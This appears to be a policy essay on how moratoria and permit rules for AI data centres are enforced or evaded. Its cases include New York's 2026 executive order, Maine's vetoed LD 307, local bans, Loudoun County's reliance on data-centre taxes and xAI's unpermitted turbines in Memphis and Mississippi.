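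Mining machines hardly need to communicate, because each makes its own guesses and reports to the pool only occasionally. All the mining traffic found in Jiangsu came to about 137 megabits per second, or 30 kilobits for each internet address, less than an old dial-up modem could carry. But training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over very fast links, so a company can't easily scatter them among sheds in different valleys. The work of running a finished model is easier to spread out, and George and colleagues note that cloud companies can send it to data centres in other countries without moving any hardware.

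Specialised Bitcoin machines are plentiful, and Chinese companies make most of them. A government also has a better chance of tracing who bought advanced AI chips, because these are scarce and come from few manufacturers. But AI chips can do many kinds of work. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022, owners of graphics processors switched them to other currencies, which undid about 30 per cent of the expected electricity saving.

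Local governments may have even more reason to protect an AI data centre than a mine, because it is a much larger investment and has the same high-tech appeal. Its size makes it easy to find but does not show what its computers are doing. Fuzhou's mine was in plain view and used a tenth of the city's power, yet officials presented it as cloud computing for years. Inspectors looking for hidden AI training would have a harder job, because the same chips can do permitted work.

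Buildings can also switch between mining and other computing. Listed mining companies, many of them American, have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, while some underused data centres in China may have taken in miners. After a ban on one kind of computing, the power lines remain, and the local government still has debts and an interest in finding another tenant.

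## Moratoria on data-centre construction, 2019–2026

When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, officials had to close businesses that were already buying local electricity. Governments that limit AI data centres have mostly stopped new ones and left existing ones running. Local officials find these moratoria easier to support because they don't reduce the income a place already has. In the United States, many towns and counties adopted moratoria before their state governments acted.

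### Singapore, Johor and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It had little land to spare, and data centres were using about 7 per cent of its electricity. The government ended the pause in January 2022 and began selecting applicants partly on energy efficiency. In 2023 it provisionally approved four projects with a total of about 80 megawatts, less than many single AI sites now use.

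Singapore is a city-state, so the government that imposed the pause on new data centres also controlled the land and the approvals. There was no separate local enforcer with a reason to ignore violations. But the government could not stop companies from building across a narrow strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which is close enough for data centres to serve customers in Singapore with almost no delay. Johor had few data centres in 2021 and became one of the fastest-growing markets in Asia within about three years.

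Johor is the best-known example of displacement in the data-centre industry, though nobody can say how much of its growth Singapore's pause caused. Land and power were cheaper in Johor anyway, and demand for computing was rising everywhere. Johor's boom also continued after Singapore began approving projects again.

Ireland restricted grid connections instead of building permits. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to consider two things before connecting a data centre: whether the local network was short of power, and whether the centre could generate its own. The network around Dublin was short of power, so new projects there could rarely get a connection. In December 2025 the regulator replaced this policy with one that lets new data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand.

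A grid company is well suited to enforcing such a limit. It gets blamed for power cuts, so it has its own reason to refuse new connections, and it doesn't depend on property tax from data centres. In 2022 South Dublin's county council tried to go further than the regulator by banning new data centres in its development plan, but a government minister ordered it to drop the ban.

### What New York's order stops

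On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide limit on data centres in the United States. Her office called it a moratorium, but *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that it is not a general ban on construction.

The order applies to any data centre that consumes, or could consume, at least 50 megawatts, enough for about 45,000 homes. If the project needs a discretionary permit from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, the department must put the application on hold. Officials can refuse these permits on the merits, and they include some permits for air pollution, wetlands and stormwater. The hold lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of how data centres affect the state's power supply,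 water, air and noise. Hochul announced a pause of up to a year, but the order sets no deadline for the study.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order also exempts any application that the department had judged complete by 14 July. A developer who had started building but still lacked a complete application is not exempt.

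The order also does not restrict local permits. Towns can still approve zoning changes and issue building permits for data centres of any size, and a large project that needs no discretionary state permit could go ahead. Few large projects are likely to qualify, because a site of 50 megawatts or more usually has many diesel backup generators and needs an air permit to run them.

The 50-megawatt threshold probably matters little for the projects now planned. According to figures from the research company Cleanview, cited in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026), New York has nine large data centres with a combined 205 megawatts, an average of 23 each. Developers plan 25 more with a combined 9,797 megawatts, an average of 392 each. A developer could still stay just under the threshold, but only by giving up most of a typical project's capacity.

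In May, Hochul still opposed a pause, telling reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium", but by October she was campaigning for re-election on one. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that voters supported the moratorium by two to one in an August poll, and that 63 per cent did not want a data centre in their part of the state even after it ended. Only 2 per cent called data centres the most important issue in the race, so she probably had more to gain from the policy's general popularity than from single-issue voters.

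### A million dollars a megawatt

The order also directed the state's economic development agency to help towns bargain with developers. On 15 September the agency published a Community Investment Framework, which recommends that developers pay the host community at least $1 million for each megawatt of demand, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt data centre. The framework is voluntary. According to Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026), each town and developer would negotiate the timing and form of the payments. The money could go towards roads, water systems, schools or housing. The agency also advises towns to limit confidentiality agreements to genuine trade secrets and to ask for yearly reports on jobs, water and energy.

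Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* describes these sums as significantly higher than developers typically pay in agreements with host communities. The agency's president, Hope Knight, justified them by saying that data centres "are not major local job generators", according to CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*.

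The payments could make later limits harder to pass and enforce. In June 2026 the town board of East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, passed a three-year moratorium after residents protested against a possible 1,000-megawatt data centre. Under the framework, a project of that size would be worth $1 billion to the town, or roughly $33,000 for each of its 30,000 or so residents. The board might find that offer harder to refuse. If it accepted, the town would also have a strong interest in keeping the data centre running under any future restriction.

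New York's legislature has passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop permits for a year for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. It would also require large data centres to fund benefits for their host communities, whereas Governor Hochul's framework only recommends payments. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that it preferred the governor's approach. Almost any company would choose the weaker of two limits, so this preference does not show that the industry shaped her order. By 23 November she had not signed or vetoed the bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She has until the end of the year to decide.

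### The mill town and the Maine veto

Maine nearly adopted a moratorium three months before New York acted. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307 with support from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026) reports that the bill would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, so it covered local permits too.

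Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium bill, LD 307, on 24 April because of one project in Jay, a town in the west of the state. Jay's paper mill had a boiler explosion in 2020 and closed in 2023, when it made up about 22 per cent of the town's tax base. After earlier attempts to redevelop the site failed, the town spent two years on a plan to put a $550 million data centre in the old mill buildings. In her office's statement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills said the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and substantial property tax. She also said that a moratorium was appropriate and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay.

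Maine's legislators had considered an exemption for existing and planned projects but rejected it by a wide margin. On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Brazil's government had ended its slave trade partly by not pursuing planters over captives they had already bought. The moratorium failed after Maine's legislators refused a much smaller concession, which would have covered one building.

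The town of Jay, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to Mills in support of the project. The developer had asked for some of that support, so Jay is not a simple case of a dependent region defending its income. Emails reported in O'Connor (2026), *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*, show that he solicited local letters to give Mills "cover" for a veto. Seth Berry, who runs the campaign group Our Power, called the concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", News From The States reported.

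The town's Select Board had voted for the project in March, and the town had lost a fifth of its tax base, so it had its own reason to want a new taxpayer. The emails do not show that it was insincere. Because the developer and the town wanted the same thing for different reasons, we cannot tell from the letters which of them the governor was serving. Nobody has reported a payment to any official.

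Even after the veto, the data-centre project stalled, and in November 2026 the mill's owner applied for new permits to restart it (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). A day later Hannah Pingree, Mills's newly elected successor, said that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centres. Melanie Sachs, the legislator who sponsored LD 307, told NEPM that an ordinary bill introduced in 2027 could not take effect until November of that year, when her moratorium would have been ending (*'Incredibly disappointed'*, 2026). Mills did set up a council to study data centres and signed a separate law excluding them from the state's business tax incentives.

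| | New York's order | New York legislature's bill | Maine's LD 307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What it stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | Data-centre permits | State and local applications |
| Length | Until the state finishes its study, announced as up to a year | One year | Until 1 November 2027 |
| Projects already under way | Spared if the state application was complete | Spared if construction had begun | No exemption for Jay |
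| Position in late November 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor's decision | Vetoed |

### Texas, Oregon and Congress

A pause in Texas would matter far more to the industry than one in New York or Maine. According to Cleanview, Texas has 98,633 megawatts of planned capacity, ten times as much as New York. The National Law Review refers to a Texas moratorium of 3 August 2026 pending a state audit, but lists it among measures that states were considering or drafting. Tom's Hardware's *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* counts Texas among the states that had already passed one. Because these accounts conflict, it is unclear how much construction the measure stopped, if any. In September the governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to penalise data centres that failed to disclose their water use, which suggests that he was still mainly regulating the industry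 rather than closing the state to it.

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, acted similarly to Hochul. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* reported that she made the request after an earlier ban on projects involving state land. In October a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. At least 15 states besides New York were considering some kind of ban or moratorium that month.

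In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on 24 June. According to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, the bill would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Most state and local moratoria respond to concerns about electricity bills, water use and noise, whereas Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to use a halt in construction to force a decision about AI itself.

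Their bill has not become law. In September, House Republicans were planning a different one to address how data centres affect electricity bills. President Donald Trump has pressed states and towns to welcome the industry.

### Why towns and counties moved first

St Charles, Missouri, was one of the first American cities to stop data-centre construction, adopting a one-year ban in August 2025. Three counties in Indiana suspended projects that year. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by 5 August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In North Carolina, more than 30 local governments had done so since February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. The trade newsletter *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that in one week of September another eight places across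 the country approved moratoria, and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban.

National totals are less reliable. Tom's Hardware puts the number of states, counties and localities with a moratorium above 500, but gives no source. Even if that is right, only a little over 1 per cent of the United States' approximately 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships have one.

These local bans are the strongest evidence that local officials do not always protect a profitable industry. A data centre can pay a lot of property tax, and developers can afford lawyers and donations. Yet elected boards in both conservative and liberal areas have rejected data centres, often without pressure from higher levels of government.

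A data centre's harms fall on the people who live near it, who can easily imagine them before construction starts. Josh Morgenthau, who owns a farm near the proposed site in East Fishkill, told WAMC that his aquifer had run dry in past years, forcing him to truck in water (*Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax*, 2026). He worried that a data centre would worsen the shortages and raise his electricity bill. The benefits are harder to imagine, because a finished data centre employs few people and nobody yet depends on it for a living. By contrast, most families in one village near the casino town of Prum already had someone working there.

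Local politicians, including those who made the rule in East Fishkill, were probably following their voters. Holland found the same behaviour in Lima, although mayors there responded by not enforcing a rule. They left street vendors alone because poor residents wanted them to.

Jay fits this explanation too. It had lost a large taxpayer and hundreds of jobs, and its officials wanted the data centre. East Fishkill's board acted against a much larger project that many residents feared. Two towns are too few for a firm conclusion, and Jay also had an empty mill with a power connection, which made its project less disruptive. But the contrast is consistent with officials being friendlier to data centres when their towns need the money more.

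Some moratoria cost a town almost nothing. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dover-Foxcroft, Maine, was considering a six-month ban although a data centre was unlikely to come there. Such a ban does not show how a town's board would treat a data centre that would bring in tax revenue.

The count of moratoria also leaves out places where the board wanted a data centre and approved the permits, since no tracker records that as a decision not to adopt a ban. To learn how often local officials resist, researchers would need to count every place that received a serious proposal and calculate what share refused.

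Most of the boards that adopted these moratoria also apply them, so they are enforcing a rule they wanted. Their conduct is therefore little evidence of how they would treat a limit that a state or national government imposed on them, as happened to justices of the peace in Brazil's coffee districts and American sheriffs under Prohibition.

### How the limits fail

A governor's veto stopped a moratorium in Maine, and New York's order has gaps in its coverage. Other limits have failed because local governments lacked the power to impose them.

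Hood County, Texas, considered a moratorium in early 2026. A state senator wrote to the county, threatening legal action and arguing that it had no authority to adopt one. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that the commissioners then rejected the proposal. Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, few of which concern land use. A commissioner who opposed data centres could therefore do little about them, even if all his voters supported him.

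The law elsewhere is more favourable but still uncertain. According to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), developers can challenge a moratorium by arguing that state law gives the local government no power to adopt one, that the government gave too little public notice, or that it used a resolution to suspend a zoning ordinance, which in many states only another ordinance can do. The article argues that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail because it excludes a lawful use of land altogether. If so, Woodford County's ban is vulnerable to a legal challenge, although the rules vary between states.

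Few courts have ruled on these questions, but developers can sometimes get a moratorium lifted without a ruling. Mondaq reports that several local governments withdrew or replaced their moratoria after developers sued. A small county may settle because it can't afford the case, whatever its officials think of data centres. To outsiders, this can look like capture because the county drops its limit within months. Incapacity is usually the better explanation when officials adopted the limit willingly and gave it up only after a lawsuit.

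Higher levels of government have often been friendlier to the industry than local ones. A Texas senator stopped a county, an Irish minister overruled a council, and Trump issued an order in late 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. Brazil moved enforcement from the coffee districts to the capital because the districts would not act against the slave trade, but an American state that takes data-centre decisions away from its towns might weaken limits in some places. This fits Bardhan and Mookherjee's conclusion that theory alone cannot determine which level of government is easier to capture.

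Hochul's order is a partial exception. Her office complained of a "patchwork" of local moratoria, and she said the state should "take control". But she left towns free to refuse data centres and has promised that developers will build only where communities want them. Maine is another, because its legislature wanted the ban and the town did not.

### Where the projects go

A moratorium can be fully enforced in one place without reducing total construction. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, made this argument in a newspaper article in April: "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else". They suggested it would be built in Virginia or overseas.

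Displacement from the American moratoria is still only predicted, and nobody has published a measurement of it like the one George and colleagues made for cryptocurrency mining. An AI data centre is also harder to move than a cryptocurrency mine, because it takes years to plan and needs a large power connection at its new site. A developer who leaves New York may lose his place in the queue for power there and have to join the back of another.

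The national effect would be small even if every project left New York. Moving all of the state's planned capacity to Texas would add about 10 per cent to what developers already plan to build there. Those plans overstate what will be built, because developers often apply for power in several places before choosing one. Some of the capacity that a state seems to lose to a moratorium may therefore never have been built there anyway.

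If a moratorium moves a data centre elsewhere, it has still worked for a town worried about its aquifer. But such displacement is a serious problem for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, who want to slow AI development as a whole. Towns that refuse a project can also make it cheaper for a poorer town to attract one, since developers still need to build and have fewer places to go. Cai and Treisman's model of competing regions predicts that some governments will then relax their rules to win the investment.

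If enough towns refuse data centres, the others could raise their prices instead of undercutting each other. Developers who badly need a site may offer more money, and New York's benchmark of $1 million a megawatt is based on the assumption that they will. The outcome depends on how many suitable sites remain, and scarce power connections limit that number.

### Is anyone looking away?

None of the cases above includes evidence that officials secretly let a company build a data centre that a moratorium prohibited, but this is only weak evidence of good enforcement. Most of the moratoria are less than eighteen months old, and reporters have paid more attention to the votes that created them than to what inspectors did afterwards. A project that violated a moratorium in July 2026 might still have no building on its site.

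Secret construction is also likely to be rarer than secret dealing in the other trades, for practical reasons. A builder needs land, a power connection, water and usually several permits, from offices that do not all answer to the same person. Any one refusal can stop the project, just as, in Shleifer and Vishny's terms, a ship that needs permission from both the harbourmaster and the police chief can be stopped by either. Neighbours who organised against a data centre will also notice if construction starts, and building one takes far longer than the single night needed for a slave landing on a beach near Rio.

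Officials who wanted to help a developer would be more likely to do it through how they interpret the rules. Under New York's order, officials have to decide whether an application was complete on 14 July, whether a permit is discretionary, and whether a building is mainly for research. Each decision is lawful, and outsiders would struggle to tell a generous reading from an honest one. Officials in Fuzhou protected a cryptocurrency mine for years, largely by calling it cloud computing.

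The size of a project can be disputed in the same way. Tony McDonald, the developer in Jay, said that his data centre would probably start at 50 to 55 megawatts and that his agreement with the power company limited it to 82. Sachs said he had told her in February that it would use between 150 and 225. IT Brew's *After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward* (2026) reports McDonald's reply that the larger numbers were only what the power company thought it could supply without upgrading the grid. All of these figures reach the thresholds in Maine's bill and New York's order. But if a project were smaller, an official who accepted the developer's starting figure could treat it as below a threshold that it would reach at full capacity.

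## Communities that depend on data centres: Loudoun County and Memphis, 2019–2026

Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington with about 440,000 residents, now gets nearly half of its local taxes from its roughly 200 data centres. A moratorium there would reduce revenue the county already spends, whereas a town that adopts one usually gives up only money it has not yet received. Memphis, Tennessee, earns far less from the data centres that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has opened there since 2024, but it is a more direct test of enforcement. xAI powered its computers with gas turbines that had no air permits, and officials in Tennessee and Mississippi had to decide whether the turbines needed them.

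### Nearly half of a county's taxes

Loudoun began trying to attract data centres because it relied too heavily on housing for tax revenue. Buddy Rizer, now its head of economic development, joined the county government in 2007. He recalls in the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data center hub* that the county lost about a third of its tax revenue when the housing bubble burst. At the time it was 81 per cent dependent on residential property.

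Loudoun County advertised itself as "Data Center Alley" and promised developers quick approval. According to City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, it had about 20 million square feet of data centres in 2019 and has almost 50 million now. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the county expects data centres to pay $417 million in property tax on buildings and $879 million on servers and other equipment. The total of almost $1.3 billion is 45 per cent of the county's tax revenue, and more than it spends on everything except schools.

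The Loudoun Coalition, a civic group that wants the county to depend less on the industry, gives the same share in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) and attributes 69 per cent of the year's new tax revenue to data centres. The taxable value of the county's homes grew by 2 per cent in 2026, while that of commercial and industrial property grew by 31 per cent. Rizer (2025), in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, put the data centres' share lower, at 38 per cent, but he was measuring an earlier year and the whole general fund, which includes income other than local taxes.

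Some of this money pays the people who would have to enforce a limit on the industry. City Journal reports that the money has helped the county raise staff wages and buy body cameras for law enforcement. The latest budget gave sheriff's deputies an average pay rise of 8.75 per cent, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Deputies in Loudoun benefit through their ordinary salaries, unlike police in the Indian stations that were short of petrol money.

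Few residents work in the data centres, since by one estimate a finished site employs only about 50 people. The village near Prum depended on casinos for wages, whereas Loudoun depends on data centres for its public budget. Most residents benefit through good schools and low taxes.

### What a fall in revenue would cost a homeowner

The county taxes data-centre equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, about five times the rate for buildings and homes. But computers lose value quickly. Suppose a company installs servers assessed at $100 million, and their value falls by $20 million a year. The county would collect $4.15 million in the first year and only $830,000 in the fifth, unless the company replaced them.

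Officials know about this risk. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that the county has had to keep approving new data centres to keep the money coming. City Journal is more optimistic, because companies replace old servers with ever more expensive chips and so pay more tax on the same building. Revenue grows this way only while they keep upgrading. The county once overestimated its revenue because power grid problems had slowed upgrades, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*.

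Since 2023 Loudoun has put tens of millions of dollars a year, most of it also from data centres, into a fund to cover such shortfalls. The fund can cover a shortfall from a bad forecast, but in a lasting decline the county would have to raise more revenue or cut spending, which its budget director, Megan Bourke, describes as its two options.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the first option would cost homeowners. Loudoun taxes homes and other real property, including data-centre buildings, at 80.5 cents per $100 of value. This property was worth $170.5 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*. Its value rose by 12 per cent in 2026, to about $191 billion, so each extra cent on the rate would raise about $19.1 million.

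The average homeowner's property tax bill was $6,280 in 2025, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025), and the county expected it to rise by $141 in 2026. That implies a home worth just under $800,000, so each extra cent of tax per $100 of assessed value would add about $80 a year to the bill.

Data-centre revenue grew by about $159 million, or 14 per cent, in the latest budget. Without that growth, the county would have needed to raise the tax rate by 8.3 cents, to 88.8 cents, to spend the same amount, and the average homeowner would have paid about $660 more. A second year without growth would open another gap if spending kept rising at the same pace.

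If data-centre revenue fell by a quarter, the county would lose $324 million. To replace it, the county would have to raise the real-estate tax rate by 17 cents, to 97.5 cents, adding about $1,350 to the average bill. If the data-centre buildings also lost a quarter of their value, each cent would raise less, so the increase would have to be just over 18 cents. If the county lost the whole industry, including the buildings, the rate would have to more than double, to about $1.74.

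A fall of a quarter would hurt the county but not ruin it. City Journal puts Loudoun's current rate about 30 per cent below the rates in nearby Fairfax and Alexandria, which must therefore be around $1.15. Loudoun's rate would still be lower than either. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year to stop the data centres. That would cover her share of the loss if she owned an average home, though there is no sign that most voters would pay as much.

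### A limit that spared existing plans

In 2000 Loudoun's zoning administrator ruled that data centres counted as offices. Companies could then build them "by right" in commercial zones, which meant officials had to approve any project that met the zoning rules. In March 2025 the Board of Supervisors ended by-right approval, and each new project now needs a public review. The board's chair, Phyllis Randall, had won election largely by promising to curb the industry's growth.

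The new rule exempted projects already in the pipeline, even those not yet under construction. These projects could add tens of millions of square feet. Unlike Maine's legislators, who would not exempt one old mill, Loudoun's board enacted its limit and kept a good deal of future revenue.

Loudoun County's reliance on data centres looks like a lawful choice by a community that benefits from them, rather than capture. By-right construction was legal, so officials didn't have to ignore violations to allow it. The board made approval harder even though the county needed the money, evidently because residents who disliked the noise and the huge concrete buildings had persuaded their representatives.

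But the board has never had to enforce a limit that would reduce its current income. If Virginia or the federal government ordered existing data centres to cut back, Loudoun's officials would face the losses calculated above, and voters who want fewer new sites might still resent paying for those losses. An outside government would be unwise to leave enforcement of such an order to the county, even if its staff were honest.

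### The terms of the deal

Virginia exempts qualifying data-centre equipment from sales tax, an exemption worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. The state loses this revenue, while the counties that host data centres collect the property tax. Loudoun therefore has little reason to oppose the exemption, much as a province in Cai and Treisman's model gains from a firm whose costs fall on the whole country. City Journal defends the exemption on the grounds that sales tax should fall on consumers, not on the equipment businesses buy.

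In 2026 some state legislators tried to abolish the exemption from the end of that year, but they failed, and it is due to last until 2035. National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) explains the compromise, a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use. A centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would pay about $9.6 million a year. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year from the whole industry, less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025. It gives the state its own direct income from data centres running at full power, but it is currently due to expire after two years, in June 2028.

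Another promise could make it harder for a future Loudoun board to forbid new data centres. In 1987 Loudoun and Fairfax created a special tax district to pay for improvements to Route 28, the main road north from Dulles Airport. Commercial landowners agreed to pay a small extra tax, and in return the counties guaranteed not to rezone the land in ways that would limit the owners' right to develop it. Much of Data Center Alley, which was built later, lies inside that district.

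Developers often ask local governments to sign confidentiality agreements, which limit what the public can find out before officials commit to a project. Sometimes even the company's name is kept secret. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for opponents of data centres, reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed such an agreement. A company may have an ordinary reason for secrecy, such as keeping land prices down while it buys a site. But residents cannot easily judge whether officials are bargaining well if they do not know which company is involved or how much power and water the project will use.

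Secrecy can also weaken enforcement later, because neighbours can report a violation only if they know what the developer promised. Some governments have limited this secrecy. Pima County, Arizona, requires confidentiality agreements to expire 90 days before any public vote. In Mooresville, North Carolina, the commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project until they knew which company was behind it.

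Rules can also fail because the penalties are too small. In Benton County, Arkansas, a company that breaks the data-centre ordinance faces a fine of $1,000, which could have no effect on a billion-dollar project even if inspectors enforced the ordinance perfectly.

Rising land prices can also tempt officials personally. In November 2025 a Loudoun businessman sold 97 acres north of Data Center Alley for $615 million, more than ten times the land's sale price four years earlier. The county earned $4 million in transfer taxes from the sale. At more than $6 million an acre, an official who owned even a small plot could make a fortune by approving data centres nearby. City Journal does not connect any official with the sale, so the sale shows only how large such a conflict of interest could be. The gains have also changed some residents' minds. One group of homeowners, already surrounded by data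 centres, has asked the county to rezone their land so that they can sell it together.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI wanted electricity for its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, sooner than the grid could supply it, so it brought in gas turbines. These burn natural gas to generate power on site, and their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, the company ran as many as 35 of them. The civil-rights organisation NAACP said that none had the permits they needed.

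The Shelby County Health Department enforces air-pollution rules in Memphis. At first it held that turbines did not need a permit if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. In July 2025 it granted a permit for 15 turbines, and the company removed the other 20.

The health department's conduct resembles forbearance, but the rule about temporary equipment gave it a legal argument for waiting. The later permit settled the status of the remaining turbines, but not whether the company should have had a permit from the start. The safest description of what happened at Colossus 1 is that the rule was unclear. The permit records do not show whether the department would have been as patient with a smaller company.

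Memphis had less tax revenue at stake than Loudoun. Civic IQ (2026), a commercial blog, puts the data centre's contribution at $25 million a year, but doesn't make clear how it reached the figure. That is about $40 for each of the city's roughly 600,000 residents, compared with almost $3,000 per resident in Loudoun. Losing $25 million would affect the city's budget, but Memphis could still pay its police. City leaders may also have valued the prestige of hosting one of the world's largest AI sites, as Fuzhou's party secretary valued his "supercomputing" centre.

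### A power plant across the state line

The company's second data centre, Colossus 2, is in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. A different regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, therefore oversees the plant.

Under the federal Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for controlling air pollution, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve it. A company generally needs one permit to build a large source of pollution and another to operate it. Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources. In July 2025 the state regulator wrote that it understood the Southaven turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. It allowed the company to run them for up to 12 months without air permits.

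xAI installed turbines in Mississippi between August and December 2025. In January 2026 the EPA said that such turbines were not exempt, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Mississippi maintained that they were.

On 14 April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI and its energy subsidiary, MZX Tech, under the Clean Air Act, which allows private citizens and groups to bring such cases. xAI was by then part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. It estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, a year.

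By October the plant had 69 turbines, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The NAACP's estimates of what the plant could emit had risen to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The formaldehyde estimate rose roughly in line with the number of turbines, and the nitrogen oxides estimate rose slightly faster. No court has yet tested any of these estimates.

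The company argued that its turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue because it could not show a direct injury, and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. The state regulator maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. The NAACP and its lawyers argue that dozens of turbines that together supply a data centre are a power plant, even if they are mounted on trailers, and that people living nearby breathe the same exhaust as they would from fixed turbines.

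In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side. It argued that permits were Mississippi's responsibility and that the state had "decided no permit was required". It also called the data centre a matter of national security, because the armed forces use a version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, for intelligence and targeting, including during the conflict with Iran. The department claimed that the federal government alone could end a citizens' lawsuit under the Act.

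Federal judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the law. On 30 October she rejected the company's own request for dismissal, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that the Constitution permits such suits. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that she also found the NAACP has standing under the Act.

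The company has lost its main legal argument in this court, but Brown has not decided whether it broke the law or owes any penalty.

### Did Mississippi protect the company?

Mississippi's reading of the rule was at least arguable when the turbines arrived. The regulator stated its view in a letter before the company installed anything, which officials secretly selling protection don't usually do. A company that relies on such a letter also has a better excuse than one that hides its equipment.

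The excuse weakened after January 2026, when the EPA disagreed. It weakened further when the state gave some of the temporary turbines five months beyond the original 12 because their permanent replacements were late. The permanent turbines have air permits, so the regulator was able to process this company's applications. A lack of staff does not explain why it let the temporary turbines run without permits for what could be 17 months.

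Mississippi had an economic reason to be lenient with xAI, which has announced a $20 billion investment in its Southaven operation. Stopping the turbines could have put some of that investment at risk. The ruling is similar to the test for capture, because a judge with no evident stake in the investment read the same state plan and reached a different conclusion. But neither the motive nor the ruling proves that the state bent the rule, since an honest regulator can also misread one. It would help to know how Mississippi treated trailer-mounted turbines belonging to companies that had not promised large investments. If it required permits from them, favouritism would be the likely explanation, but if it exempted them all, this would look more like a lenient reading that happened to benefit xAI.

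On current evidence, the Southaven case began as a dispute over an unclear rule but later looked more like regulators choosing not to enforce the law against a large investor. Regulatory capture is possible but unproven.

Moving enforcement to Washington would probably not have stopped the turbines. The EPA had said that they needed permits, but the Justice Department then joined the company in court. The federal government now had its own interest in the data centre because its armed forces were using the company's software. That interest could influence the government's position without any official taking money, and the Justice Department openly gave it as a reason to end the case. Brown replied that national security was irrelevant to the question before her.

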